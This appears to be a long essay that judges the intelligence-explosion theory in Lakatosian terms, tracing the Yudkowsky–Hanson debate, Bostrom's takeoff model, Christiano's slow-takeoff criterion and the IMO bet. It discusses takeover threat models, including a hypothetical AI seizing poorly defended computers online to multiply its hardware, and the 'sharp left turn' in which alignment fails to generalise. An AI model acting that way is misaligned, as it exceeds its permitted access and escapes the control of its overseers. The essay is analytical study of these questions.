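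Self-improvement might also give almost nothing. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might speed itself up once, by perhaps 50 percent, and then never again. EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved a few of them and then stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either flatline or go "foom". For it to improve at a pace people could follow, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

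The keyhole is mathematically wider than that. In the more general equation d*y*/d*t* = *my*ᵃ, growth is exponential if *a* is 1. If *a* is larger, growth keeps accelerating and *y* in theory becomes infinite within a finite time. If *a* is smaller, *y* keeps growing rather than flatlining, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With *a* = 1/2, for example, *y* eventually grows as the square of time. The constant *m* determines whether the steep part of a curve takes a week or a century. Yudkowsky did not claim that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. He expected jumps and bottlenecks that no smooth curve would capture, and made only qualitative predictions.

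Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came from evolution. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not need ten times as long for each further step towards human intelligence. Hanson replied that a factor of four fell far short of showing that natural selection had escaped diminishing returns. Hanson was right, because the premise missing from I. J. Good's argument was the point in dispute. Yudkowsky himself noted another weakness in the evidence, which was that designers with insight might take the easy improvements first and then slow down, even if blind evolution had sped up.

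Yudkowsky had separate reasons for expecting one AI to pull ahead. A slowly improving AI might rent many computers or seize poorly defended ones on the internet, and the extra hardware could be enough to start the runaway phase. He contrasted the five million years in which brains on the human line grew fivefold with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also expected an AI's improvements to be hard to transfer. Biological humans could not install them at all, and two AIs with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program, trained separately, would store the same concept differently. In 2008, he noted, hardly any AI program used knowledge that another program had already processed.

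Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to build tools that help to improve one another, and to keep them secret until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it, because tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. He argued that, among other conditions, one competitor gains a larger lead over the rest when success depends on a few crucial choices and little information leaks out. He thought that farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than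 earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He argued that the mouse did little to improve Engelbart's own brain. This is a fair answer, since one failed project can't show much about a feedback loop it never completed. But Engelbart's story does count against the assumption that a small team with the right insights can do without everyone else.

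### What each expected people to observe

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's view of history. He reasoned that if changes to the improver matter most, growth should have accelerated most with natural selection and human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Instead, growth seemed to have jumped by similar amounts with the first humans, with farming and with industry, and writing was more plausibly a result of farming than its cause.

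Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought of deriving such predictions, and that growth in numbers was a poor measure of how fast evolution or research was working. A new kind of wolf that hunts better but eats more may even leave fewer wolves. He was right about the wolves, but he had also written that after a change to the improver "everything proceeds faster from there", and Hanson quoted this in response. The anomaly was therefore genuine by the first of Lakatos's five questions, because it conflicted with something a supporter had said. Yudkowsky removed it by loosening the connection between the theory and the record, and he predicted nothing new. This was a small ad hoc₁ revision, made years before anyone complained of such revisions in connection with language models.

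Hanson wanted theorists to test their ideas on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky replied that several ideas usually fit the familiar cases. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might be a trend over calendar time, an effect of rising investment, or the result of a certain amount of human thought. All three explanations fitted the record in 2008, and they would make different predictions only when computers began to do the research. This is Duhem's problem again, and it weakened Hanson's extrapolations without supporting Yudkowsky's alternative.

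On 3 December 2008 Yudkowsky came much closer to a test by listing outcomes that his analysis did not allow:

- A self-modifying AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that hardly modifies itself up to human level and then slightly beyond, and it goes on improving smoothly without an explosion.
- Many specialised AIs, none of them more capable overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy speeds up together.

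He took the last of these to be Hanson's view, but warned that he might have misunderstood it. He also thought it unlikely but possible that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly to average human ability because the AI understood too little of its own workings to take over the job. He wrote that this "would count as a hit against me to some degree".

The second item gives the theory an upper limit. If AI passes the level of a very smart human, becomes mildly superhuman and still improves smoothly under human direction, Yudkowsky's 2008 theory is wrong. "Mildly superhuman" is vague, and he did not say how to measure it for a system that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. But he stated the limit long before anyone needed it to defend the theory.

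He had described the trigger the day before. He thought an AI might start improving itself at a fairly primitive stage, but he expected the runaway phase to begin when it could do AI theory as human researchers do. He said the AI would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code.

Hanson's expectations were just as testable. He thought software copies of human brains would probably arrive in about two to six decades, before hand-written AI. He expected progress on hand-written AI to remain slow and to need a few big insights and many small ones. He also expected competitors to share enough ideas and standards that none would get far ahead of the rest.

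### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, named the quantity in dispute "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent, and it can then use the extra intelligence in the same way. The returns are how much each round yields for the next. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had stated the premise missing from Good's argument as a "proportionality thesis": within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

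The model for the argument was the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Although the underlying process was smooth, a tiny change in *k* could determine whether the reactor settled down or ran away.

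Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1. For instance, an amount of work *w* might improve the AI only by log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, reinvesting the gain raises the return by about a tenth of a percent, and reinvesting again adds practically nothing. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would. In the "combustion", *k* is just above 1. AIs gradually take on more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up, but each AI contributes only a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1 even for improvements that an AI can make at once, by rewriting its software or getting more servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

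The returns parameter *r* in the growth equations of the 2020s differs from *k*, although both have a threshold at 1. A *k* above 1 means only that growth continues, whereas an *r* above 1 means that the growth rate rises. Ordinary exponential growth, which is Yudkowsky's "combustion", has an *r* of exactly 1.

He warned that each scenario brought in many auxiliary assumptions. He also proposed turning each position into explicit curves for the return on investment and working out which curves the known history of brains, chips and chess programs would rule out. This plan is the beginning of a positive heuristic, which Good's verbal argument had lacked, though the paper left most of the mathematics as an open problem.

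### Bostrom's two comparisons

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, from the project, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula cannot be wrong, because recalcitrance is measured only by how much progress a given effort brings, so only Bostrom's claims about the two terms could be wrong.

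Bostrom expected optimization power to rise, at first because people would put more effort into AI as they saw it approaching human level. Later the AI would reach what he called the crossover, the point where most of its improvement comes from its own work. After that, each gain in intelligence would add to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls, growth is faster than exponential.

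Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well fall around human level. One missing insight could be holding back a system that was otherwise nearly complete. A machine that had just learned to read properly could absorb a library, and there might already be spare computers for good enough software to use. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to this chapter, he judged a fast or medium takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, did not think the argument held. Bostrom's reasons describe things that could happen but don't show how likely they are.

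Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate takeoff as one that lasts months or years, and a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries. Many people now call a one-year takeoff fast, but it was moderate on his scale.

Bostrom also compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between projects. Suppose a leading project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, before the rival reaches the crossover in month 15. If the takeoff lasts ten years instead, a six-month gap matters much less, and the rival has time to copy or catch up. Bostrom found typical gaps of a few months to a few years in past races for technologies such as the atomic bomb and satellites. He concluded that a takeoff of days would almost certainly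 give the first project a decisive lead, that a slow one probably would not, and that a moderate one could go either way.

Bostrom's version is therefore consistent with a lead of a few months before takeoff, and with AI that helps its makers without replacing them. In the first stage of his takeover scenario, as the companion guide *Superintelligence 8* outlines it, researchers build an AI that becomes more and more helpful at improving itself. It becomes the main force behind its own progress only in the next stage.

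### Hard core and protective belt

All three men's theories require the returns on self-improvement to be high enough for progress to accelerate and sustain itself. This claim is the best candidate for the hard core. Good took it for granted, and the other two argued for it. The assumptions in the table vary between authors, and a supporter could give up any of them and still expect takeoff.

| Claim | Author and date | How explicit | What people should observe if it holds |
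|---|---|---|---|
| Hard core: returns on self-improvement sustain acceleration | Good, 1965; Yudkowsky, 2008; Bostrom, 2014 | Good assumed it, the others stated it | Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress keeps speeding up |
| Insight matters more than computing power | Yudkowsky, 2008; Singularity Institute, before 2013 | Stated | Advances follow new ideas, and more hardware for old methods brings little |
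| A small team suffices | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Implied | The leading project needs few people and little money |
| Little economic use comes first | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Implied, with exceptions | No AI does a wide range of paid work until shortly before takeoff |
| Ideas do not leak | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Stated for improvements that AIs make to themselves | AI systems learn from scratch, and rivals cannot copy the leader's gains |
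| The trigger is self-rewriting code | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Stated, along with the ability to do AI theory | A program speeds up by editing itself |
| Spare computing power is available | Yudkowsky, 2008; Bostrom, 2014 | Stated | An AI can multiply its hardware without waiting for new factories |
| The leader's head start is long compared with the takeoff | Bostrom, 2014 | Stated as a condition for a decisive lead | The leader finishes before its rivals get far |

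Several entries rule out less than critics might want. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, and Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of 2008, or even of 1996, could run a mind about as formidable as a human one. But he allowed that programmers without fundamental insight might stumble on a self-improving AI by finding tricks that worked. He regarded this as the nightmare case, because nobody would understand the result well enough to make it safe. The success of methods that nobody fully understands therefore doesn't contradict his view, though the large part that computing power played in that success is harder to reconcile with it.

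The assumption about economic use is an inference from what he wrote about jobs. He thought an AI that could replace a human in one demanding job, such as biological research, would also be able to learn many other jobs. If so, AI should go from narrow to general with little time in between for a large market in partly general AI. His exception for smooth progress up to average human ability leaves some room for such a market, but relying on it means accepting the "hit" he had conceded.

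In the 2020s, some supporters said that takeoff must wait until AI can do AI research, that most of the improvement must come from AI itself, or that a modest lead becomes decisive only if takeoff is quick. The first condition dates from 2008 and the other two from 2014, so none of them is a later rescue of the theory. However, the early versions of the theory gave no way to measure the conditions. For example, the crossover is the point where AI supplies more than half of the optimization power, but nobody had a unit for optimization power. A supporter who later chooses a measure adds something new to the theory, so the date of that choice matters.

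### If the core were drawn elsewhere

The claim that a single project will pull ahead fits better in the belt than in the core. Good's argument does not include it. Yudkowsky asked in 2013 whether one AI "or a global population of AIs" could reach the critical point, and treated local and distributed explosions as a separate topic. In Bostrom's account, whether one project pulls ahead depends on timing. One could still argue that the claim belongs in the core, because it was the main subject of the 2008 debate and without it Yudkowsky's forecast looks much more like that of Hanson, who also expected an abrupt change in growth. A supporter who accepts that several companies may go through takeoff side by side would then have abandoned the programme. If the claim is in the belt, a supporter can give it up without abandoning the programme, though the theory would still lose much of what had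 set it apart from its main rival.

Self-rewriting code is a weaker candidate for the core. If it were the core, the programme would be easy to refute, because people could build far better AI by training new systems without any program editing itself. Yudkowsky would also have left the programme by 2017, when he called recursive self-improvement only one input into the wider question of how capability grows. Good's argument required only that machines design better machines, which a machine could do without modifying itself.

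*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from 2020, distinguishes fast progress from sudden progress. It says the old argument established that AI above human level would be enough for very rapid growth. Whether progress jumps on the way there depends on a further claim, that the ability to self-improve appears all at once, as a chain reaction does when a pile of uranium reaches a critical size. If AI can help with research a little before it can help a lot, progress should start to accelerate earlier and more smoothly. Gradual acceleration before human level counts against the whole programme if the sudden threshold is part of its hard core, but refutes only the "flat or foom" version of 2008 if the threshold is part of the protective belt.

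Like the single project, the threshold belongs in the belt because Good's argument works without it. But some gradualists also accept the core that remains, including, according to the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The core separates believers in fast takeoff from people who expect a fizzle. The dispute with gradualists is about how suddenly the acceleration starts and how many projects share in it, which are both questions about the belt, so supporters can't win it by pointing out that the core has survived.

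## Deep learning and the demand for advance predictions, 2012 to 2021

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest at recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Its method, deep learning, was decades old in outline, but it now worked because researchers had far more labelled pictures and much faster chips for training. Over the next nine years they extended it to speech, translation, games and text, and larger networks trained on more data kept doing better. In 2020, for example, the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, which predicts the next word of a text. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was over a hundred times the size, and it could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples.

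None of these systems improved by rewriting its own code, and their builders had not first worked out how thinking works. This was the first serious anomaly for the theory as Yudkowsky had stated it in 2008, but not for Good's version, because Good had expected vast neural circuits.

The evidence counted most heavily against the belief that insight matters more than computing power. In 2021 Yudkowsky called it "very unpleasantly surprising" that such simple designs could begin to generalise, and that they improved so fast with more computing power. The assumption that a small team would be enough partly held up. By Yudkowsky's account, the group behind the Go program AlphaGo had about 15 people, but it also had Google's chips. The evidence also went against the expectation that ideas would not leak. Google researchers published the transformer, GPT-3's basic design, in 2017, and by 2020 developers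 routinely started with networks that other people had trained.

The effect on the assumption about spare computing power is harder to judge. If a laboratory already needs an enormous cluster to train its best AI, the AI can't easily find one thousands of times larger. But a cluster that can train a model can later run a great many copies of it. The hard core was unaffected, because no AI was yet doing most of the work of improving AI.

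Deep learning was also awkward for Hanson, who had expected slow progress. As late as 2017, he estimated that human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress.

### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the progress in Go confirmed his side of the 2008 debate. Hanson (2016) replied in *How Different AGI Software* that one secret invention can transform a firm's product, but no single invention changes a national economy much, because the economy is the sum of what very many firms do. He argued that AI able to do nearly all economically useful mental work would be as broad as a nation, whereas a Go program is one product. If supporters of a local takeoff thought AI innovations were unusually large and general, Hanson wrote, they should compile a dataset of software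 projects to show it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view.

DeepMind announced a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. Earlier versions had used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and had first learned from expert games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned without human games. It ran on four of Google's AI chips and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

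Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence against Hanson's view, which he understood to be that stored knowledge and specialised components from many companies should prevent any one laboratory from racing ahead. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and its program had improved. In about two years, computers had also gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than all of them. Yudkowsky concluded that progress could look like "foom" without any self-improvement. He granted that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate its own practice. But he argued that if Hanson now meant to rely on the messiness of the real world, he should write that assumption down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

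Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple tools with superhuman performance, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool, and he had never claimed that there would be no more. He expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of many tools, so he learned little from finding another one. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had removed complexity, since earlier Go programs had relied on much Go-specific knowledge.

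The table applies the five questions to both readings as of 2021.

| Question | Yudkowsky: Go supports fast local gains | Hanson: Go is too narrow to be a test |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Very fast progress without the self-improvement on which most of his 2008 argument rested | One laboratory passed all the others with a simple design and no stored expertise |
| Change and date | Fast gains can come before self-improvement (2017) | Little: the 2008 dispute already concerned power over the whole economy |
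| New prediction | The climb from first competence to superhuman skill keeps getting shorter (stated in 2021) | Broad AI will need many tools from many teams |
| Did rivals expect it? | Partly: Christiano also expected such climbs to take years, not decades | No |
| Observed? | Not yet | Not yet, and GPT-3 pointed the other way |

AlphaGo does not count in favour of Yudkowsky's revised theory, since he revised the theory in response to it. He admitted that he would not have predicted it and had lost money betting against such rapid progress. His defence was that events had gone further in the direction he had argued for than he had expected. That is a reasonable point against Hanson, whose forecast was further off. But both were wrong, and someone who had predicted even faster progress could have been closer than either.

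Hanson was right that one board game is weak evidence about an economy, but GPT-3 weakened this reply. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much the same points applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. An off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had again beaten many kinds of specialised programs, this time on varied tasks.

### A slower doubling before a faster one

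Christiano, the third forecaster, accepted in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that AI would eventually cause explosive growth, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would happen first. He defined a slow takeoff as one with a full four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. World output was growing at 3 or 4 percent a year, which doubles it in about two decades. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

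Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. A gradual takeoff therefore means larger effects earlier. By the time the most powerful systems arrive, the world will have already changed, and the AI industry will have many well-funded competitors, which makes it hard for one project to leap ahead. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at it before it is great at it.

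Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, whose achievements differ widely despite their similar brains. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful. Yudkowsky thought this explained the case away. He replied that if a small change to a brain can open up so many new abilities at once, designs with that property exist, and AI developers may find one.

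Both men could point to precedents. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns, which improved over centuries from weapons worse than crossbows, with aircraft and nuclear weapons, which came suddenly. Few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several advances in quick succession. The physics of nuclear weapons imposed a threshold, so even a huge investment would not have made progress gradual. Christiano compared Go to flight. Before AlphaGo, others had published a trend showing that Go programs had gained roughly one stone of handicap a year since 1980. In 2021 Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best system was about five years ahead of its nearest competition, then recalculated and settled on about ten years ahead of schedule, which he admitted was a much bigger jump. He attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field of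 hobbyists and small teams. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it afterwards and said he shouldn't get much credit for it.

His criterion for takeoff does rule something out. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output, *a*, grows *g*-fold each year. Total output first doubles within a year when

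1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), or *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier AI produced 1/81 as much, so total output has just about doubled since then, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, and total output has risen by just 12.5 percent over the previous four years, so Christiano is wrong. In this model, he was therefore predicting that AI output would grow less than about threefold a year. A takeoff that is "slow" by this standard can still take AI from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent in four years.

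The rule also had some support from economic history. Kokotajlo looked for cases in which output doubled without having doubled over the preceding period four times as long. One candidate, the doubling of world output within 300 years after 1300, doesn't strictly break the rule. Output didn't double over the 1,200 years before 1300, because it had fallen since 1100, but it did double over the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

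*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls output an overrated measure, and Yudkowsky found it almost irrelevant. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because regulators would keep useful AI out of industries such as housing and medicine. He was therefore willing to predict that output would not double in any four-year period before then. Such a doubling would count against him, but only the catastrophe could prove him right, whereas Christiano could be proved right years before any catastrophe.

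### The search for a bet

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* line by line in an online chat, and over the next week he and Christiano discussed it at length, with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra joining in. Yudkowsky said that the kind of people taken in by such essays were also surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's own views, as far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right. To claim that events had surprised his opponents, Christiano said, "you've got to be able to say something in advance". He offered to bet on almost any subject Yudkowsky chose, including scores on AI tests, income from language models, wages, robots and the size of industries.

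Yudkowsky had several reasons for offering few advance predictions. His confident claims were about AI well above human level, which he compared to a rocket that has left the turbulence of the atmosphere. He said he didn't know much about the period before that. On ordinary questions he would extrapolate the trend, as Christiano would, so the two would often give the same answer. He expected some trends to break sharply upwards, but he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be one of them, so he would need to bet on many trends at once. He also considered revenue a poor guide, because the decisive system might be an odd prototype that had never earned any.

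Cotra argued that if Yudkowsky expected more upward breaks than Christiano did, he could bet on a basket of AI tests and win on average. Yudkowsky said he might buy such a bet if Christiano sold it cheaply enough, but they never agreed on one. Christiano made riskier forecasts. For example, he predicted that competition would reduce Nvidia's large markup on AI chips and that its shares would lag behind those of other AI companies. He had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when the other chip companies he picked rose 50 percent and Nvidia rose 70 percent.

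Yudkowsky and Christiano did find some differences between their predictions that people could observe before the end. Yudkowsky thought that spending of more than $50 billion on a single AI project would begin to look like the world Christiano expected, and that $10 trillion would favour Christiano's view by a factor of about 20. He also thought that GPT-3 lacked a deep core of general intelligence, and that a successor would need a larger design change than any between GPT-1 and GPT-3 to acquire one. Christiano expected bigger networks with modest adjustments to be enough. This disagreement could have provided an excellent test, since it concerned the assumption that deep learning had damaged. But when Christiano listed possible changes and asked which were large, the answers suggested that researchers were already making large ones more than once a year. Yudkowsky conceded that this made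 the prediction hard to bet on.

### Odds on an Olympiad gold medal

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano made their only forecasts that clearly disagreed and would soon be settled. The question was whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students with six problems, where gold usually requires solving five, sometimes four. Forecasts on the site Metaculus then gave AI about an 8 percent chance of meeting the "IMO Grand Challenge", a proposed test that required a gold medal, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more. Christiano started at 4 percent. He then went through ten past contests and found two in which he could imagine a machine winning gold and four that looked difficult but possible, so he doubled his estimate to 8 percent.

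Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set down the terms:

- An AI built before the contest wins gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits: Christiano 8 percent, Yudkowsky 16 percent.
- Such an AI solves the hardest problem: Christiano 4 percent, with no figure from Yudkowsky. The hardest problem meant number 6, unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. In those cases number 3 counted instead.

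Neither man cared whether the AI was open-source, as the Grand Challenge required. A note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* clarified the deadline. Both had mentioned the end of 2025, but Christiano explained that his 8 percent referred to an AI built before that year's contest.

The bet was for credit, measured in bits, rather than money. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit, because he thought it twice as likely as Christiano did (log₂(16/8) = 1). If there was no gold, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13). Christiano also committed to raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent after a gold, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. He would not change either probability after a silver or bronze.

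In 2024 a DeepMind system reached the silver standard, though it took up to three days on some problems. It solved number 6, but that year number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule counted number 3 as the hardest, and the system didn't solve it. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, all but number 6, which was just enough for gold. The market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won the bet on gold. The results were also consistent with Christiano's low odds on the hardest problem.

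Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about AI progress. By bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. An easier or harder set of problems could have changed the result of the bet, even with the same AI. Christiano had anticipated this when he looked up the old contests, and it was one reason he made a separate forecast about the hardest problem.

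Even so, Christiano had given the event only 8 percent, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving it 16. But he arrived at that figure by seeing the Metaculus forecast and thinking it too low, not by deriving it from a theory of self-improvement. Plenty of people who didn't believe in "foom" agreed with him, and one of them, commenting on Christiano's post, thought most deep-learning researchers would go higher than 16 percent. The forecast therefore fails both the comparative condition for a novel prediction and the requirement that a prediction follow from the programme. It supports a separate belief, that AI would progress faster than cautious forecasters thought.

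One argument for giving the theory more credit is that Christiano, an opponent, said beforehand that a gold medal would move him from 30 to 50 percent on a hard takeoff. This means he considered a medal a little over twice as likely if such a takeoff was coming than if it was not, and an opponent's advance commitment deserves some weight. He reasoned that a win would suggest that engineering effort, rather than the smooth growth of networks, sets the pace. But in the same post he said that the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem-proving and there was hardly a trend to break. By his own account of Go, jumps should happen in fields that so few people work on. The medal is thus weak evidence that AI can advance abruptly, and almost no evidence about the returns when AI improves AI.

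### Silence before a threshold

The best defence of Yudkowsky's reluctance to predict is his comparison of AI to a nuclear reactor, which he repeated in reply to Christiano's point about mediocre self-improvement. Anyone extrapolating the useful power from uranium piles in November 1942 would have learned nothing about the chain reaction that December. If AI has a threshold like this, the theory need not predict exam results or company revenues in the years before it. The threshold was already in the 2008 version, so Yudkowsky did not invent it to answer Christiano.

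But Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers to the pile, and from the counts they could work out roughly which layer would start the chain reaction. Christiano proposed a similar measurement for AI, the speed at which people and AI together improve AI. If AI one day made the whole field twice as fast, he expected the next doubling to take perhaps six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure real progress in AI, and asked what a graph of it would have on its vertical axis. That was a fair question in 2021, but without an answer to it his theory predicted a threshold and gave no way to measure how close AI was to reaching it.

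Events in a period can't support a theory that implies nothing about that period. Yudkowsky wanted such support when he cited AlphaGo and GPT-3 against people who reasoned like Christiano. Christiano said he could accept a disagreement with no consequences before the end, but he rightly added that neither side should then boast of its record.

Yudkowsky demoted self-improvement to one of several sources of rapid gains. This change was mildly progressive compared with Hanson's view, because it implied that simple designs would keep beating accumulated expertise, and GPT-3 bore this out. It added nothing to Christiano's view, since he also expected this from larger networks.

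Another change made the theory harder to refute. In 2008 Yudkowsky had ruled out an AI that passed human level and kept improving smoothly without an explosion. In 2021 he said he could imagine developers scaling a system to somewhat above human level without self-improvement, and that a period of AI at that level, short of superintelligence, now seemed more plausible to him. To his credit, he openly drew this lesson from the success of deep learning. But he did not replace the old prohibition with a new one, so the revision was ad hoc₁. The prohibition he relaxed had also offered the clearest way to refute the theory while there was still time to notice the failure.

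## Useful AI before takeoff and the conditions added, 2022 to 2025

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3. Collier (2025) reports in *More Was Possible* that it had 700 million weekly users by September 2025. People used this one system to write, translate, program and ask for advice, and no takeoff had happened. Bostrom's version of the theory could accommodate this because it allowed for AI that helps people for some time before it can replace them. But it was an anomaly for Yudkowsky's 2008 version, which left little time for a large market in partly general AI.

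Yudkowsky once predicted more explicitly, as Collier recalls, that AI would spend almost no time in the gap between a village idiot and Einstein. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, called this an understandable view at the time that had turned out to be "quite wrong". Mowshowitz (2025), who quotes Ladish in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly defends the prediction because AI will probably cross the gap in years rather than decades and most people err in the other direction. But a crossing that takes years matches what Christiano had expected, rather than Yudkowsky's "almost no time".

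Some supporters replied that the trigger had not yet occurred. Others thought chatbots were the wrong kind of AI, or that the danger had never depended on a fast takeoff.

### Waiting for automated research

The first reply is that takeoff begins when AI can do all or nearly all of the work in AI research, which it could not do in 2025. Even some people who doubt there will be sudden jumps accept something like this. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks AI might well go from automating AI research to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) in months or years.

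Most of this condition predates the anomaly, since Yudkowsky had stated a similar trigger in 2008. The "nearly all" requirement seems newer, because Bostrom's crossover only required AI to supply more than half of the effort.

There is a good reason for the stricter wording. Suppose that research needs many kinds of task in fixed proportions, that AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and for nothing, and that people move to the tasks that remain. Research then speeds up by a factor of

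1/(1 − *f*).

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. So if AI does a third of the work and there is no explosion, supporters of fast takeoff have nothing to explain, because by this formula research goes only one and a half times as fast.

The trigger alone does not explain why so many people found AI useful before takeoff. The explanation also requires that AI become good at other jobs before it becomes good at AI research, as Christiano expected. He argued in 2022 that improving AI is one human activity among many, so there is no reason for AI to master it first. He guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. He also forecast that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions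 of dollars a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky's older writings suggested that an AI would be exceptionally good at programming, because people have no part of the brain built for it and are bad at it for their level of intelligence. Such an AI could reach the trigger while it was still of little use for anything else. The arrival of useful AI before takeoff therefore refuted an assumption about the order in which AI learns jobs. Supporters who now point to the trigger have replaced that assumption with their rival's without saying so.

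This correction is reasonable, and the formula adds the prediction that progress will speed up modestly for a long time and then very steeply as AI takes over the last tasks. But gradualists also expect AI to accelerate research before it replaces researchers, so only the steep part could favour fast takeoff. The prediction also depends on what "nearly all" means, since automating 99 percent of tasks would have ten times the effect of automating 90 percent. In the following years, researchers tried to supply a number using growth models.

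### A jump that need not come from self-improvement

In 2022 Nate Soares gave the second reply its name, the "sharp left turn". Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), whose best-known thinker is Yudkowsky. Soares expected that an AI's abilities would suddenly begin to extend far beyond what it was trained on, but that the training that had made it behave well would not extend with them.

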